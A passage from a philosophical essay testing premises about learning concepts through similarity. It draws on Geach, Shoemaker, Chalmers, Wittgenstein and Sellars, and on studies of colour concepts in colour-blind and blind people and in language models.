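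Models of learning can hide this problem. Nosofsky and Johansen, in *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, argue that a single model, based on similarity to remembered examples, accounts for many results that seemed to show people following rules. Such models usually let some features count more than others. If one of them gave all the weight to the legs of the shapes in the Liège experiment, it would sort the shapes exactly as a rule about legs would. Its success would show that the rule can be written as a measure of similarity, but not whether the students found the rule by noticing a likeness.

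### "Not", "or" and "four"

In *Mental Acts*, the British philosopher Peter Geach (1957) attacks *abstractionism*, his name for the view that people acquire a concept by attending to one feature of what they experience and ignoring the rest. In Locke's example, a child does this when she keeps only what her nurse and her mother have in common. Geach thinks that no concept is formed this way, and that this is easiest to see with logical words.

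Nothing in the visible world looks like "not" or "or". A red ball is not blue and a lump of coal is not sweet, but they share no feature of "not-ness" for a child to pick out. Abstractionists therefore looked for features in the mind. Bertrand Russell connected "or" with a feeling of hesitation. But a diner who reads that the price includes soup or salad understands the word whether or not she hesitates. And a man who hesitates at the edge of a cold lake thinks of alternatives only if he already sees the situation as a choice between going in *or* staying out.

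Number words raise a different difficulty, which both Geach and the German logician Gottlob Frege point out. The same object can be counted as one pack, four suits or fifty-two cards. A child can't learn "four" by looking at it and ignoring everything but its number, because it has no particular number until somebody says what to count. She has to think of the cards as suits before she can count four.

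Geach's argument is less convincing for the smallest numbers. Babies who have seen several pictures of two dots look longer when three appear, so they seem to register a likeness between pairs well before they can count. But they can do this only up to three or four. Nobody learns "nineteen" by noticing how groups of nineteen look, and a child who can count can reach nineteen without ever having seen such a group.

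Geach even rejects abstraction for colours. A red ball is also coloured, but a child can't attend to its being coloured while ignoring its redness, because these aren't two separate features. So attention to a feature can't explain how she gets both "red" and "coloured" from the same ball. This is a problem for Locke's account, but premise 3 provides an answer. The child can learn "red" from the ball's close resemblance to other red things, and "coloured" from its weaker resemblance to blue things.

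No such answer is available for "not" and "or". Perhaps children acquire them by learning to reason. For instance, they might get used to concluding that a mitten is in the drawer when they know that it is in the drawer or the basket and that it isn't in the basket. Or the concepts may be innate. Descartes, who did not think that babies contemplate innate ideas, compared them to diseases that people are born with a tendency to contract, as Gross and Rey report in *Innateness*. Such a tendency might need some experience to trigger it, but the experience wouldn't have to contain anything that resembled "or".

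### What the later concepts rest on

Locke thought that all ideas ultimately come from experience. In Gross and Rey's summary, he held that simple ideas come from sensation and that the mind builds the others by compounding, comparing and abstracting. If he was right, "prime number" is no exception to the restricted form of premise 3. A pupil needs the concept of a number to understand the definition. She acquired that concept by counting, and she learned to count on fingers and spoons that she could already see were alike. "Guest" similarly depends on concepts of people and houses.

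Descartes objected that some ideas could not have come from the senses, because the figures that geometers study cannot be perceived. Nobody has seen a perfectly straight line. But people have seen some edges straighter than others, and they might get the idea of perfect straightness by imagining a series of ever straighter edges. To do this, they would need to notice a likeness that comes in degrees.

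A concept first based on similarity can also come to be defined in another way. In *Naturalizing Kinds*, Khalidi gives the example of vertebrates, which biologists first grouped by their backbones. Once biologists accepted evolution, they defined the group mainly by descent from a common ancestor, and it now includes some animals without a backbone. A student today could learn this definition without comparing any skeletons, but she would still need concepts of animals and their offspring, which she presumably acquired from animals that looked alike.

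The concepts "not" and "or" do not fit Locke's plan, because a mind needs them to build other concepts. The definition of a prime, for example, says that *no* other number except 1 divides it. "Not" and "or" are therefore counterexamples to premise 3, even when it covers only first concepts and what people build from them. But they do little to undermine the conclusion about general knowledge. Someone with only logical concepts might have the general knowledge that nothing both is and is not so, but she would know nothing about fire or tomatoes. The conclusion needs to be limited to general knowledge that people gain from experience. Kant set the same limit when he wrote that without homogeneity there would be no *empirical* concepts.

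Putnam's concept of an elm is the most difficult case within that limit, since experts had noticed the relevant likeness among elms for him. But to rely on them, he still had to recognise the word "elm" when he heard it from a different speaker or in a different tone of voice. The same is true of anyone who learns a concept from a definition. These concepts therefore depend on a likeness between utterances of a word, which nobody needs to feel. Speech-recognition software also treats two utterances of "elm" as the same word, presumably without experiencing any sound.

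## Similarity between qualia and what it explains

Speech-recognition software can sort sounds without hearing anything, so premise 4 is false if it covers every system that registers a likeness. A defender can restrict the premise to learners who have experiences. On this version, the child registers the likeness between the ball and the mitten only because they look alike to her.

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker describes perception in much this way in *Phenomenal Similarity* (1975). Quine had defined the innate spacing of qualities by how animals respond to training. Shoemaker thinks that anyone willing to talk about experiences will naturally say instead that a creature has a suitable spacing if similarities in how things look, feel and sound to it correspond to similarities between the things. He compares this correspondence to Leibniz's pre-established harmony, with natural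 selection in the place of God. He offers this account as a natural description, but doesn't argue that a mind could register similarity only in this way.

In Shoemaker's account, perceiving that two things are alike involves *having* similar experiences, but not being *aware* that they are similar. The child who groups the mitten with the ball is attending to those objects and need not think about her experiences at all. Shoemaker supposes that dogs never think about their experiences, because they lack the concepts for it. So the fact that toddlers don't examine their own minds is not an objection to premise 4.

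### Knowing that two experiences are alike

An adult can shift her attention from the mitten to how it looks, and notice that it looks much as the ball did. Shoemaker gives two reasons for rejecting the idea that she does this by a kind of inner perception, in which she has experiences of her experiences and finds those alike.

The first is a regress. If she notices that her experiences are alike by having similar experiences of them, she could notice that these further experiences are alike only by having yet more, and so on. Someone could stop the regress by saying there is a top level, where experiences may be alike but nobody can notice this.

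The second reason applies even if there is a top level. Perception can go wrong, so two apples can look the same colour when they aren't. If people perceived their experiences, it could seem to someone that two apples looked the same colour to her when they didn't. Shoemaker thinks this is clearly impossible. He accepts that people make mistakes about their experiences, but denies that any of these mistakes is like an illusion.

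He admits that he has no fully satisfactory account to replace it. He suggests that the ability to notice one's experiences comes with the ability to perceive, for anyone who has the right concepts. It would hardly make sense for someone to say she knows there is a tree in front of her but has no idea whether she sees one.

### A notion nobody could learn

Shoemaker argues that nobody could have a notion of phenomenal similarity as a simple, indefinable relation that everyone knows from examples. It may seem to be such a relation if people notice likeness among their experiences directly.

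Experiences have features as contrived as "grue", such as having the look of ripe tomatoes before noon or the look of grass afterwards. Experiences that share such a feature are "similar" in a contrived sense, and there are countless such relations. Someone who says that similarity is simple has to explain how she came to mean ordinary similarity by "similar", and not one of these other relations.

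She might say that she attended to an experience and named one of its features "P". To use the name again, she has to remember the feature, which she can do only if experiences with that feature regularly leave a certain kind of trace. So the feature must be projectible, as green is. If it had no regular connection with anything else, she could apply "P" to the right experiences only by luck, and Shoemaker concludes that she would not have named that feature. The same goes for "similar" as applied to experiences. Calling the notion of similarity innate doesn't help, because she still couldn't know that she was applying the same notion on two occasions.

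He adds a dilemma. If two of a person's experiences seem alike to her, then normally they are alike. If this is part of what "alike" means here, the notion of likeness is tied to that of awareness, and so isn't simple. If it isn't, and likeness need not be projectible, she has no reason to believe that experiences which seem alike really are.

The first half of the dilemma is unconvincing because a notion can have necessary ties to others and still be indefinable. Nothing can be red and green all over, for example, but that doesn't define "red". The point about memory is more convincing, since a likeness that left no regular trace would be useless to a learner, whatever it was in itself.

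### Colour that inverts every minute

Wittgenstein advised his readers to get rid of the idea of a private object by supposing that it changes constantly while their memory constantly deceives them. Shoemaker develops this supposition into a detailed case.

A woman's colour experience inverts every minute, so that tomatoes look to her as grass did a minute before, and grass as tomatoes did. She always misremembers how things looked in the minutes when her colour experience was different from now, so it seems to her that tomatoes have looked the same all along.

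An ordinary inversion, without the trick of memory, would show in a person's behaviour. Shoemaker imagines someone who keeps his stamps in a yellow box and his paper clips in a blue one. If he reaches for the blue box while holding a newly addressed envelope, this is some evidence that blue now looks to him as yellow used to. The woman makes no such mistakes. She recognises and matches colours perfectly, so it sounds absurd to say that she is wrong about how half her past looked. But scientists might discover that her brain switches between two states every minute, and that in other people this switch goes with a change in how colours look.

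To settle the matter, Shoemaker distinguishes two sets of features. *A-features* are the ones that alternate. He defines *B-features* from them, so that two of her experiences share a B-feature in either of these cases:

- they share an A-feature, and both fall in odd-numbered minutes or both in even-numbered ones
- they have opposite A-features, and one falls in an odd-numbered minute and the other in an even-numbered one

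In the table, P and Q are opposite A-features, and X and Y are B-features.

| Minute | Tomato, A-feature | Grass, A-feature | Tomato, B-feature | Grass, B-feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | X | Y |
| 2 | Q | P | X | Y |
| 3 | P | Q | X | Y |
| 4 | Q | P | X | Y |

The tomato in minute 1 and the grass in minute 2 share the A-feature P, but she never confuses them. She also recognises the tomato in minute 2 at once, although its A-feature is the opposite of the one it had in minute 1. Her abilities follow the B-features throughout. When she says that tomatoes look the same as they did a minute ago, she is right if she means B-features and wrong if she means A-features. Shoemaker thinks it would be perverse to take her to mean A-features, just as it would be to take an ordinary speaker's "green" to mean "grue". He concludes that the looks of things are whatever explains a person's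 ability to recognise them and tell them apart, which implies that tomatoes have looked the same to her all along.

### Similarity defined by its effects

Shoemaker therefore defines two experiences as phenomenally similar if, when a person has both in mind, they tend to make her aware of a similarity between objects in their perceptible qualities. She has an experience in mind if she is having it or correctly remembers it. The similarity between objects need not be real. If a white ball under a red lamp seems to match a red one, the two experiences are phenomenally similar even though the balls differ in color.

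When Shoemaker read the paper in Mexico City, the British philosopher Gareth Evans objected that this is circular. Similar experiences are supposed to make people believe that two objects are similar. But any two objects are similar in some respect, as anyone who reflects already knows. So the belief must be that they are similar in a *perceptible* respect. A perceptible property seems to be one that tends to give people similar experiences, and similarity between experiences is what Shoemaker set out to define.

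He gives two answers. The first is to redescribe the belief as one that the objects have some similarity that accounts for the relation between the experiences of them. That relation is in fact phenomenal similarity, but the definition doesn't have to mention this. The second is that some circular definitions are harmless. A definition would be useless if it said only that experiences are similar if they tend to make people believe that they are similar, but his also brings in objects, perception and causes, and so connects similarity with other things we understand.

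Evans's problem seems to return in the first answer, since any two experiences stand in many relations, such as one coming before the other, and the definition must specify which of them the belief is about. The second answer is better. Someone can learn how buying and selling are connected from a dictionary that defines "buy" by "sell" and "sell" by "buy". But this answer creates a problem for premise 4. If we can't understand either perceptible or phenomenal likeness without the other, we can hardly use one to give a basic explanation of the other.

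Given how Shoemaker defines similarity, the restricted premise 4 is nearly true by definition. If the child's experiences of the ball and the mitten make her aware that the two are alike in colour, those experiences count as similar for that reason. Saying that she noticed the likeness through the similarity of her experiences is then a little like saying that opium puts people to sleep by its power to cause sleep. Some relation between the experiences makes her aware of the likeness, but calling it "similarity" identifies it only by that effect.

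### Tomatoes that never look the same twice

Premise 4 is informative only if its defender means a likeness in how experiences feel that is distinct from what they lead people to think or do. We can then ask whether a learner needs this likeness.

Suppose a greengrocer called Nell picks out tomatoes by sight and never makes a mistake. Yet each time she glances at one, the way it looks to her is unlike any earlier look in hue, brightness or anything else. Where a machine might only sort them, she also knows that tomatoes bruise easily, wonders how many will come in the next delivery, and would correct herself if one turned out to be wax. Everything else looks, sounds and tastes to her as it does to other people.

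Nell has the concept of a tomato, if a concept is a capacity to think of many particulars as being of one sort. Something in her must respond to tomatoes in the same way each time, or her success would be a coincidence. Perhaps her visual system detects their shape and the light they reflect, classifies them as tomatoes, and produces an arbitrary visual experience as a side effect. She would then register their likeness without any similarity between her experiences of them, and premise 4 would be false of her.

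A defender might say that Nell doesn't register a likeness, because the word "tomato" seems to her to come from nowhere. However, people often recognise a face without being able to say what they recognised it by. Nell can also check her judgements, since her customers agree with them and the things she calls tomatoes taste alike. But these checks rely on tastes and voices that are similar from one day to the next, so her case shows only that she can recognise tomatoes without their looking alike to her, not that she could do without similar qualia altogether.

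Whether she has a concept of how tomatoes look is a different matter. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, distinguishes several ways of thinking about an experience of red, and most of them carry over to Nell:

- She can think of the look that tomatoes usually give *people*. This picks out something, but she knows it only by description, much as a person might know of a song she has never heard.
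- She can think of the look that tomatoes usually give *her*. This picks out nothing, because there is no such look.
- She can attend to a tomato and think of *this* look, for as long as it lasts.

So she has a general concept of tomatoes, but her only general concept of how they look to her is a list of unrelated looks with a common cause.

### Dancing qualia

Nell's story has two versions. In one, she notices the novelty and says of each tomato that she has never seen anything look like that. In the other, she doesn't notice it and insists that tomatoes look as they always have.

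Shoemaker can accept the first version. Her experiences make her aware of a difference in how things look, so the experiences count as dissimilar, and she must recognise tomatoes without seeming to see a similarity in their visible qualities. He would reject the second version for the reason he gave about the minute-by-minute inversion. If she treats all the looks as the same and sorts perfectly, there is nothing left that could make them different.

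Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, finds unnoticed changes of this kind implausible for another reason. He asks the reader to suppose that a silicon copy of his brain, with the same organisation down to the level of single neurons, would have a blue experience where he has a red one. Then he argues in steps:

1. Scientists could get from his brain to the copy by replacing a tenth of the neurons at a time. Nobody can get from red to blue in ten steps too small to notice, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference to the experience.
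2. For that step, they could build the silicon circuit beside the neurons it replaces and fit a switch between the two.
3. When someone flips the switch, the apple on his desk goes from red to a clearly different colour, and back again when they flip it back.
4. The organisation of his brain is the same either way, so he does and says exactly what he would have done otherwise. He notices nothing, even with his full attention on the apple.

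Chalmers calls these *dancing qualia*. He thinks that if they could happen, only "the most slender of threads" would connect consciousness with thought, and they might be happening to everyone now, since the molecules in our brains constantly change. He therefore concludes that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. He admits that his argument doesn't strictly rule out changes at the edge of attention, or differences as slight as those between Goodman's matching shades, but he thinks both unlikely.

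This conclusion concerns the laws of nature. Chalmers grants that dancing qualia may be logically possible, though only barely. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle allows for worlds with other laws, where systems organised in the same way differ in experience. So if premise 4 is a claim about every possible mind, the second version of Nell's story still counts against it. If it is only about creatures under our laws, Chalmers's principle supports it, because people organised as we are would have similar experiences of tomatoes whenever their brains responded to tomatoes in the same way. But then brain organisation would account for both the sorting and the similar looks, and the looks need not be what makes the sorting possible.

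### A realist's reply

Many philosophers will object that two experiences make a person think the objects are alike *because* the experiences feel alike, so, contrary to Shoemaker, their feeling alike can't consist in the tendency to make her think so. Shoemaker can answer that we may identify a relation between experiences by its effects even though it causes them. Similarly, we count a substance as a poison because it harms people, and it still causes the harm.

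Realists about qualia deny that anyone can define qualities of experience by what they do. Chalmers's work on phenomenal concepts, which are concepts of experiences in terms of what it is like to have them, gives these realists a better reply. He uses the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who learns every physical fact about colour in a black-and-white room and then sees something red for the first time. Chalmers holds that when she attends to how it looks, the quality itself becomes part of her concept and settles what the concept is true of. She doesn't first need to be able to recognise the quality again. Shoemaker argued that a person can name only a feature that leaves regular traces in memory. On Chalmers's account, a person needs such traces to use the name later, but not to have a definite quality in mind now.

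A realist can apply this to the woman whose colours invert. She attends to a tomato and forms a concept of its present look. A minute later, that concept is no longer true of how tomatoes look to her, although she thinks it is. But within a single minute, two of her experiences share an A-feature exactly when they share a B-feature, so attention to the present look can't by itself settle which of the two she has in mind. The realist has to add that A-features are real qualities and B-features aren't, because B-features depend on the time. Speakers who began with B-features could say the same about A-features, so the realist also needs something like David Lewis's view that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words people start with.

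That position is respectable, but it doesn't support premise 4. The woman still recognises tomatoes after each inversion, even though, according to the realist, they no longer look the way they did before. A realist who thinks the inversion is possible must therefore accept that people can register likeness without phenomenal similarity. The restricted premise has something to explain under the realist's notion of similarity but is doubtful, whereas Shoemaker's definition nearly guarantees the premise and leaves it little to explain.

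### Wittgenstein's diary

Premise 4 suggests a picture of learning in which the child keeps the look of the first ball in her mind as a sample and compares later looks with it. Wittgenstein attacks the idea of such a sample in his argument against a private language.

Wittgenstein uses "private language" to mean a language whose words refer to "what can be known only to the speaker", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* translates him. He imagines a man who keeps a diary of a certain sensation and writes "S" on every day that he has it. The man can't define "S" in words, so he concentrates on the sensation to memorize its connection with the sign. Wittgenstein replies that this is an empty ceremony unless it makes the man remember the connection *correctly*, and that nothing here could count as correct. All the man can say is that "whatever is going to seem right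 to me is right". *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* sets out one version of the reasoning, which starts from the premises that any language needs a difference between being right and seeming right, and that a private language has none.

An ordinary ache illustrates the problem. Today's ache is dull and worse at night, like last week's, but unlike last week's it is behind the eyes. The man can't tell from the remembered ache which of these features matters for calling today's ache "S".

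The later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* reports the familiar objection that the argument rests on doubts about memory and so would rule out public language too. A speaker who asks others whether she has used "red" correctly has to remember what they told her. This objection is good if Wittgenstein's point is that the man's memory may be unreliable, but it fails if his point is that there is nothing for the man's memory to get right.

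Chalmers responds to the second point that the argument requires too strong a kind of repetition. A person could form a concept moments before dying and never use it again. It is enough that the concept *would* be true of some experiences and false of others, and the quality the person attended to when forming it can determine which. On this view, being right differs from seeming right, because whether tomorrow's ache has the quality doesn't depend on what the man writes in his diary.

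But Chalmers also says that two people with identical visual experiences could attend to the same spot and form different concepts, one of a precise shade of red and the other of a broader range. He attributes the difference to what each brings to the act of attention. This seems to grant Wittgenstein part of his case, since the sample alone doesn't fix how broadly "the same again" applies. Philosophers still disagree about whether phenomenal concepts are consistent with the private language argument as a whole. Papineau, in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Private Language Argument*, holds that they are not, while *Phenomenal Concepts are Consistent with Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument* replies that the apparent conflict comes from mistaken or narrow readings of one or the other.

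The child's situation is easier than the diarist's because her father corrects her and "red" applies to things they can both see. How those things look may help her give the right answer, but it doesn't have to be the standard for what is right.

### Sellars on awareness of resemblance

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars makes a related criticism of the empiricists Locke, Berkeley and Hume. They disagreed about how people think of colour in general, but according to Sellars, all three assumed that merely having a sensation of a particular shade makes a person aware of that shade as a sort of thing that can recur.

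Sellars then considers a theory that seems to avoid this assumption, on which a child learns "red" by associating the word with a class of things that resemble one another. But the theory still makes the assumption if she must first be aware *that* they resemble one another. Resemblance is itself general, since it holds between many pairs, and the theory doesn't explain how she is aware of it. Sellars prefers what he calls *psychological nominalism*, the view that all awareness of sorts and resemblances is "a linguistic affair". He warns against picturing a child learning to talk as an adult in a strange forest on a dark night, who already knows dimly what kinds of things surround her and lacks only a clear view and the names.

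In *'Psychological Nominalism' and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds*, O'Shea (2017) explains that having the concept "red" takes more than saying the word when something red appears. Speakers must also follow the norms of the language, for instance by calling apples but not bananas red, and by inferring that whatever is red is coloured.

This is a strong objection to any version of premise 3 or premise 4 on which the learner judges that things are alike before she has any concepts, but it doesn't apply to the versions that remain. Price's learner is struck by a likeness without judging that it exists, and Shoemaker's perceiver has similar experiences without being aware that they are similar. Sellars himself allows that sensations of red may be an essential link in the causal chain by which "red" comes to apply to red objects, and denies only that the word therefore stands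 for the sensations.

Sellars's larger claim, that all awareness of likeness depends on language, is less secure. Chalmers objects that Sellars asserts it without argument, and thinks a person can be acquainted with a quality without having a concept or a word for it. Sellars later softened the claim. In a 1981 paper that O'Shea quotes, Sellars wrote that bees inherit the ability to map their surroundings, that humans undoubtedly inherit a primitive ability of the same kind, and that an innate awareness of "something as something" before language is "perfectly intelligible". This fits the evidence that babies notice that cups with bottoms hold things long before they can say so.

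### Concepts of things and concepts of experiences

Nell's case and Sellars's remark about sensations both depend on a difference between concepts of things and concepts of experiences. "Tomato" and "red" apply to objects. A learner's experiences may help her acquire these concepts, but the concepts aren't about her experiences, and a learner like Nell could have them if she were guided by something other than how things look.

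Concepts of experiences seem to support premise 4 much better, but even some of these don't need phenomenal similarity. Shoemaker quotes two philosophers, Don Locke and Alan Donagan, who deny that how a sensation feels is what makes it a pain. Locke says pain is the sort of sensation that bodily damage causes and that leads to pain behaviour. Donagan says two people both have toothache if each has something frightful that he would naturally express by holding his jaw, whether or not the two feel the same inside. He thinks it doesn't even matter if one person's toothache changes, as long as he doesn't notice. If Locke and Donagan are right, "pain" could apply to a lifetime of sensations that had no feeling in common beyond being frightful. Saul Kripke holds the opposite view, that pain is essentially a matter of its "immediate phenomenological quality". As Shoemaker says, Kripke's view is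 closer to common sense, since the other seems to imply that a sensation that felt exactly like a pain could be a tickle.

Premise 4 is strongest for concepts that group experiences by how they feel. If "the taste of cinnamon", understood this way, is true of two of a person's experiences, they must feel alike in some way. But even for such a concept, she may need only one experience to form it, if Chalmers is right that it only has to be *capable* of applying to others. She may not need any. Lee's *Knowing What It's Like* mentions a being that materialises by chance as an exact internal duplicate of an adult. This being arguably has concepts of tastes and colours that it has never experienced, much as Price's one-second-old cat has a capacity to recognise mice.

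Experiences do have to recur for a learner to keep such a concept and improve it. Lee imagines a woman, Ms Scarlet, who has lived in a black-and-white room. Her captors let her into another room for five minutes a day to look at a hundred labelled colour chips in different shades of red. After the first visit she can pick out the scarlet experience, but she sometimes mistakes vermilion or crimson for it. After a hundred days she hardly ever does. Lee takes this to show that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees. If the scarlet chip had looked entirely different at each visit, as tomatoes do to Nell, the later visits could not have improved her knowledge of how it looks. She also could not have learned anything general about that look, such as that it is more like the look of vermilion than that of pink.

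These concepts are unlikely to be among the first that a child acquires. The philosopher de Sá Pereira argues that people can recognise an experience as having phenomenal blueness only after learning that blue things usually cause such experiences in them. That may be too strict for pains, which babies surely notice before they know anything about causes. It is plausible for colours, since parents teach the word "blue" with blue things, and most children can use it well before they talk about how things look *to them*. The argument about general knowledge applies premise 4 to a learner's earliest concepts, such as "red" and "mitten", which are concepts of things.

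## Colour concepts in colour-blind and blind people

People who have been blind from birth have no colour qualia, so they lack similar colour qualia, as does the imaginary Nell, whose tomatoes never look the same twice. If a learner can recognise likeness in colour only by having similar colour experiences, these people should have no concept of red and no general knowledge about red things. In a release from the National Eye Institute (2021), the neuroscientist Marina Bedny traces a milder version of this expectation to Locke. In this version, a blind person could learn the arbitrary fact that tomatoes are "red" but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

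### From ratings to a map

To find out how someone thinks colours are related, researchers usually ask how similar two colours are and repeat the question for many pairs. They then turn the answers into distances and look for a map on which similar colours lie close together.

Suppose a woman's answers put four pairs of colours one step apart: red and yellow, yellow and green, green and blue, and blue and red. Red is about 1.4 steps from green, and yellow is the same distance from blue. The four colours fit at the corners of a square on a flat sheet, but they don't fit on a line. If red, yellow and green are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, blue has to be at 1 to be one step from both red and green, which puts it on top of yellow.

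Real answers fit together less neatly, so a computer program finds the positions that match them best. For people with normal colour vision, nine common colour names form a rough circle from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and violet back to red.

Such a map shows how a person judges colours, which may not be how they look to her. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper tested colour-blind people first with only the names of colours and then with the colours themselves. Their answers about the names produced the usual circle, but when they saw the colours, the circle collapsed, with red and green close together. A colour-blind person can therefore know that red and green are very different colours even though they look much alike to him. He can't have learned this just by comparing his own experiences of them.

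### Matching maps without labels

Researchers who compare two people's maps normally assume that the two people's experiences of the same red patch correspond. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *Is my "red" your "red"?*. Their program receives two maps without colour labels and matches each point on one with a point on the other that has similar distances to its neighbours. The researchers then check whether the program has matched red with red.

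The method works only if the maps are irregular. One can lay the square of four colours over a copy of itself in eight ways, by turning and flipping it. All eight preserve every distance, but only one matches every colour with itself. If the whole space of colours were that regular, one could not tell from the distances whether one person's red matched another's red or another's green.

Kawakita and colleagues showed pairs of patches in 93 colours to 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with colour blindness, mostly red-green. Nobody judged more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled answers within randomly chosen groups of 128 people and compared the groups' maps. The table shows averages over twenty such comparisons.

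| Groups compared | Best match is the same colour | Same colour is among the five best matches |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The maps of the typical and colour-blind groups were similar overall, and in one comparison their distances had a correlation of 0.66. The program still failed to match them, probably because reds and greens were close together on one map and far apart on the other.

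Kawakita and colleagues regard matching maps as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences, because quite different qualia could be related in the same way. Pooling people's judgments also hides differences between individuals, which they plan to study by collecting thousands of judgments from each person.

In a 2025 study by Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues, Japanese and Chinese children and Japanese adults rated the similarity of nine colours. BBC Science Focus' *We finally know whether people see colours differently, scientists say* reports that their answers were remarkably alike. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, the vision scientists Bosten and Franklin (2025) reply that it is unclear what such results can show about colour qualia, and that noisier answers from the younger children could explain the small differences between ages.

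Their general doubt is reasonable, since Shepard and Cooper's colour-blind participants, when asked about colour names, gave answers that didn't reflect how the colours looked to them. But in the study by Kawakita and colleagues, the colour-blind groups placed reds near greens, as expected if they were judging by what they saw. The ratings probably capture something about how colours look, but they don't show that anyone needs to experience how colours look to form colour concepts. People who have never seen colour provide better evidence on that question.

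### Colour names without colours

Shepard and Cooper also asked six adults who had been blind from birth to judge colour names. Their answers showed hardly any trace of a colour circle, only separate clusters of warm and cool colours. This suggested that people need to see at least some colours to learn how colours are related.

Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, repeated the test with more people. She recruited 48 college students in and around New York. Sixteen had been totally blind since infancy, 16 had lost their sight later, at an average age of about 15, and 16 could see. Each student ranked all 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity. Marmor told them to count two colours as similar if they blend into each other, as white blends through grey into black.

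All three groups produced a colour circle. The early-blind group's circle differed from the others only in swapping two neighbouring pairs, gold with yellow and purple with violet. Five of these students said they had thought of a rainbow or a colour wheel, but ten said they hadn't, and their circle was just as good. They told Marmor they had picked up what they knew from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice about what to wear.

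The early-blind students agreed with one another much less than the sighted or late-blind students did. The circle accounted for 79% of the variation in the sighted students' rankings and 72% in the late-blind group's, but only 44% in the early-blind group's. It fitted one early-blind student's rankings very well and another's hardly at all. It tended to fit better for early-blind students with higher verbal intelligence scores, though the same was true of the sighted students.

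Later studies mostly agree with Marmor. In 2018, Armin Saysani and colleagues compared blind and sighted people's concepts of colour using similarity ratings of colour words. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the two groups share knowledge of how colours are related (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 2025). In a 2021 study, Saysani's group asked 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people to place colour words on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. Van Paridon and Lupyan reanalysed the answers in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence* and found the groups remarkably similar, although the blind participants again varied more.

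That variation may come from differences in what people have heard and read. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2026) describes research in which how blind people grouped colours varied with their experience of colour words. Sighted people who have heard little about turquoise can learn about it by looking at it, which blind people can't do.

### A blind child's "look"

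Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied how blind children learn words for vision. According to Hauptman and colleagues, Landau and Gleitman's 1985 book describes a four-year-old called Kelli who had never seen colour but knew that it belongs to physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes.

*The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child* (Landau and Gleitman, 1984) explains how a child might acquire such concepts. Landau and Gleitman asked a blind three-year-old and four blindfolded sighted children to "look at" or "touch" various objects. When asked to look at a table, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it, while the blind child kept her head still and ran her hands over it. To her, looking meant examining something with her hands. When told to touch the table but not look at it, she only banged on it, and when told that she could now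 look, she explored its surface.

She also knew that other people look at things in a different way than she did. She held up an object at a distance when asked to let her mother see it, but put it in her mother's hand when asked to let her touch it. To stop her mother from seeing something, she put her body in the way. She had apparently learned how sight works from what people said and did, without any experience like seeing.

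In recordings, her mother said things like "Let's see if Granny's home", but never used "give" or "put" in that kind of sentence. Landau and Gleitman argue that such grammatical patterns, together with what is happening when the child hears a word, help her work out which verbs are about perceiving.

### Lemons, cars and fairy-tale books

Someone could learn that red is close to orange without understanding anything else about colour. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues therefore tested what 20 adults born blind and 19 sighted adults infer about the colours of things.

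The blind participants were less likely than the sighted participants to know the colours of particular objects, such as bananas. But when Kim and colleagues asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to be the same colour, both groups thought natural things, such as lemons, were much more likely to match than most manufactured ones, such as cars. Both groups also recognised that manufactured objects are likely to match when their colour serves a function, as it does for stop signs.

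The participants also judged how likely two people were to use an object in the same way. This time both groups gave higher ratings to manufactured things, so the blind participants weren't assuming that natural things are more uniform in every way. Blind participants drew a somewhat smaller distinction between the colours of natural and manufactured things than sighted participants did. The two groups' inferences were nearly identical for invented objects, which nobody could have heard about.

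These inferences about colour are general knowledge in the relevant sense. A blind person who has never heard of a certain fruit can infer that two fruits of that kind will probably be the same colour. She reasons from a theory of why things have the colours they do, much as people infer that a man who jumps into a pool fully clothed is drunk.

Hauptman and colleagues tested the role of such theories by asking 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. They paired objects of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book with an instruction manual, and fruit sweets with painkillers. Both groups gave more colours to the object that benefits from being colourful. On average, individual blind participants' estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. When explaining their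 answers, sighted people tended to mention books they owned, whereas blind people said that bright colours hold a child's attention.

Text-only language models learn from words without any senses, so they offer a rough measure of how much of this knowledge language carries. When GPT-4 estimated how many colours the objects have, its answers had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Van Paridon and Lupyan used a simpler program that represents each word by the words that appear near it. After training on fiction, it partly predicted where both groups placed colours on scales such as cold to hot. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from the scale made little difference, but removing sentences with linking words, such as "ice" for blue and cold, weakened the predictions considerably. Text therefore conveys much of its information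 about colour indirectly, and a reader could absorb it without ever seeing it stated. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) compared GPT-4's ratings of 93 colours with people's, and could not match GPT-4's ratings with the map of colour-blind people. Kawakita and colleagues report that such ratings do match the map of people with typical vision, but they don't conclude that the models have qualia. Ordinary language apparently preserves the colour similarities that most of its speakers see.

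### What blind learners still depend on

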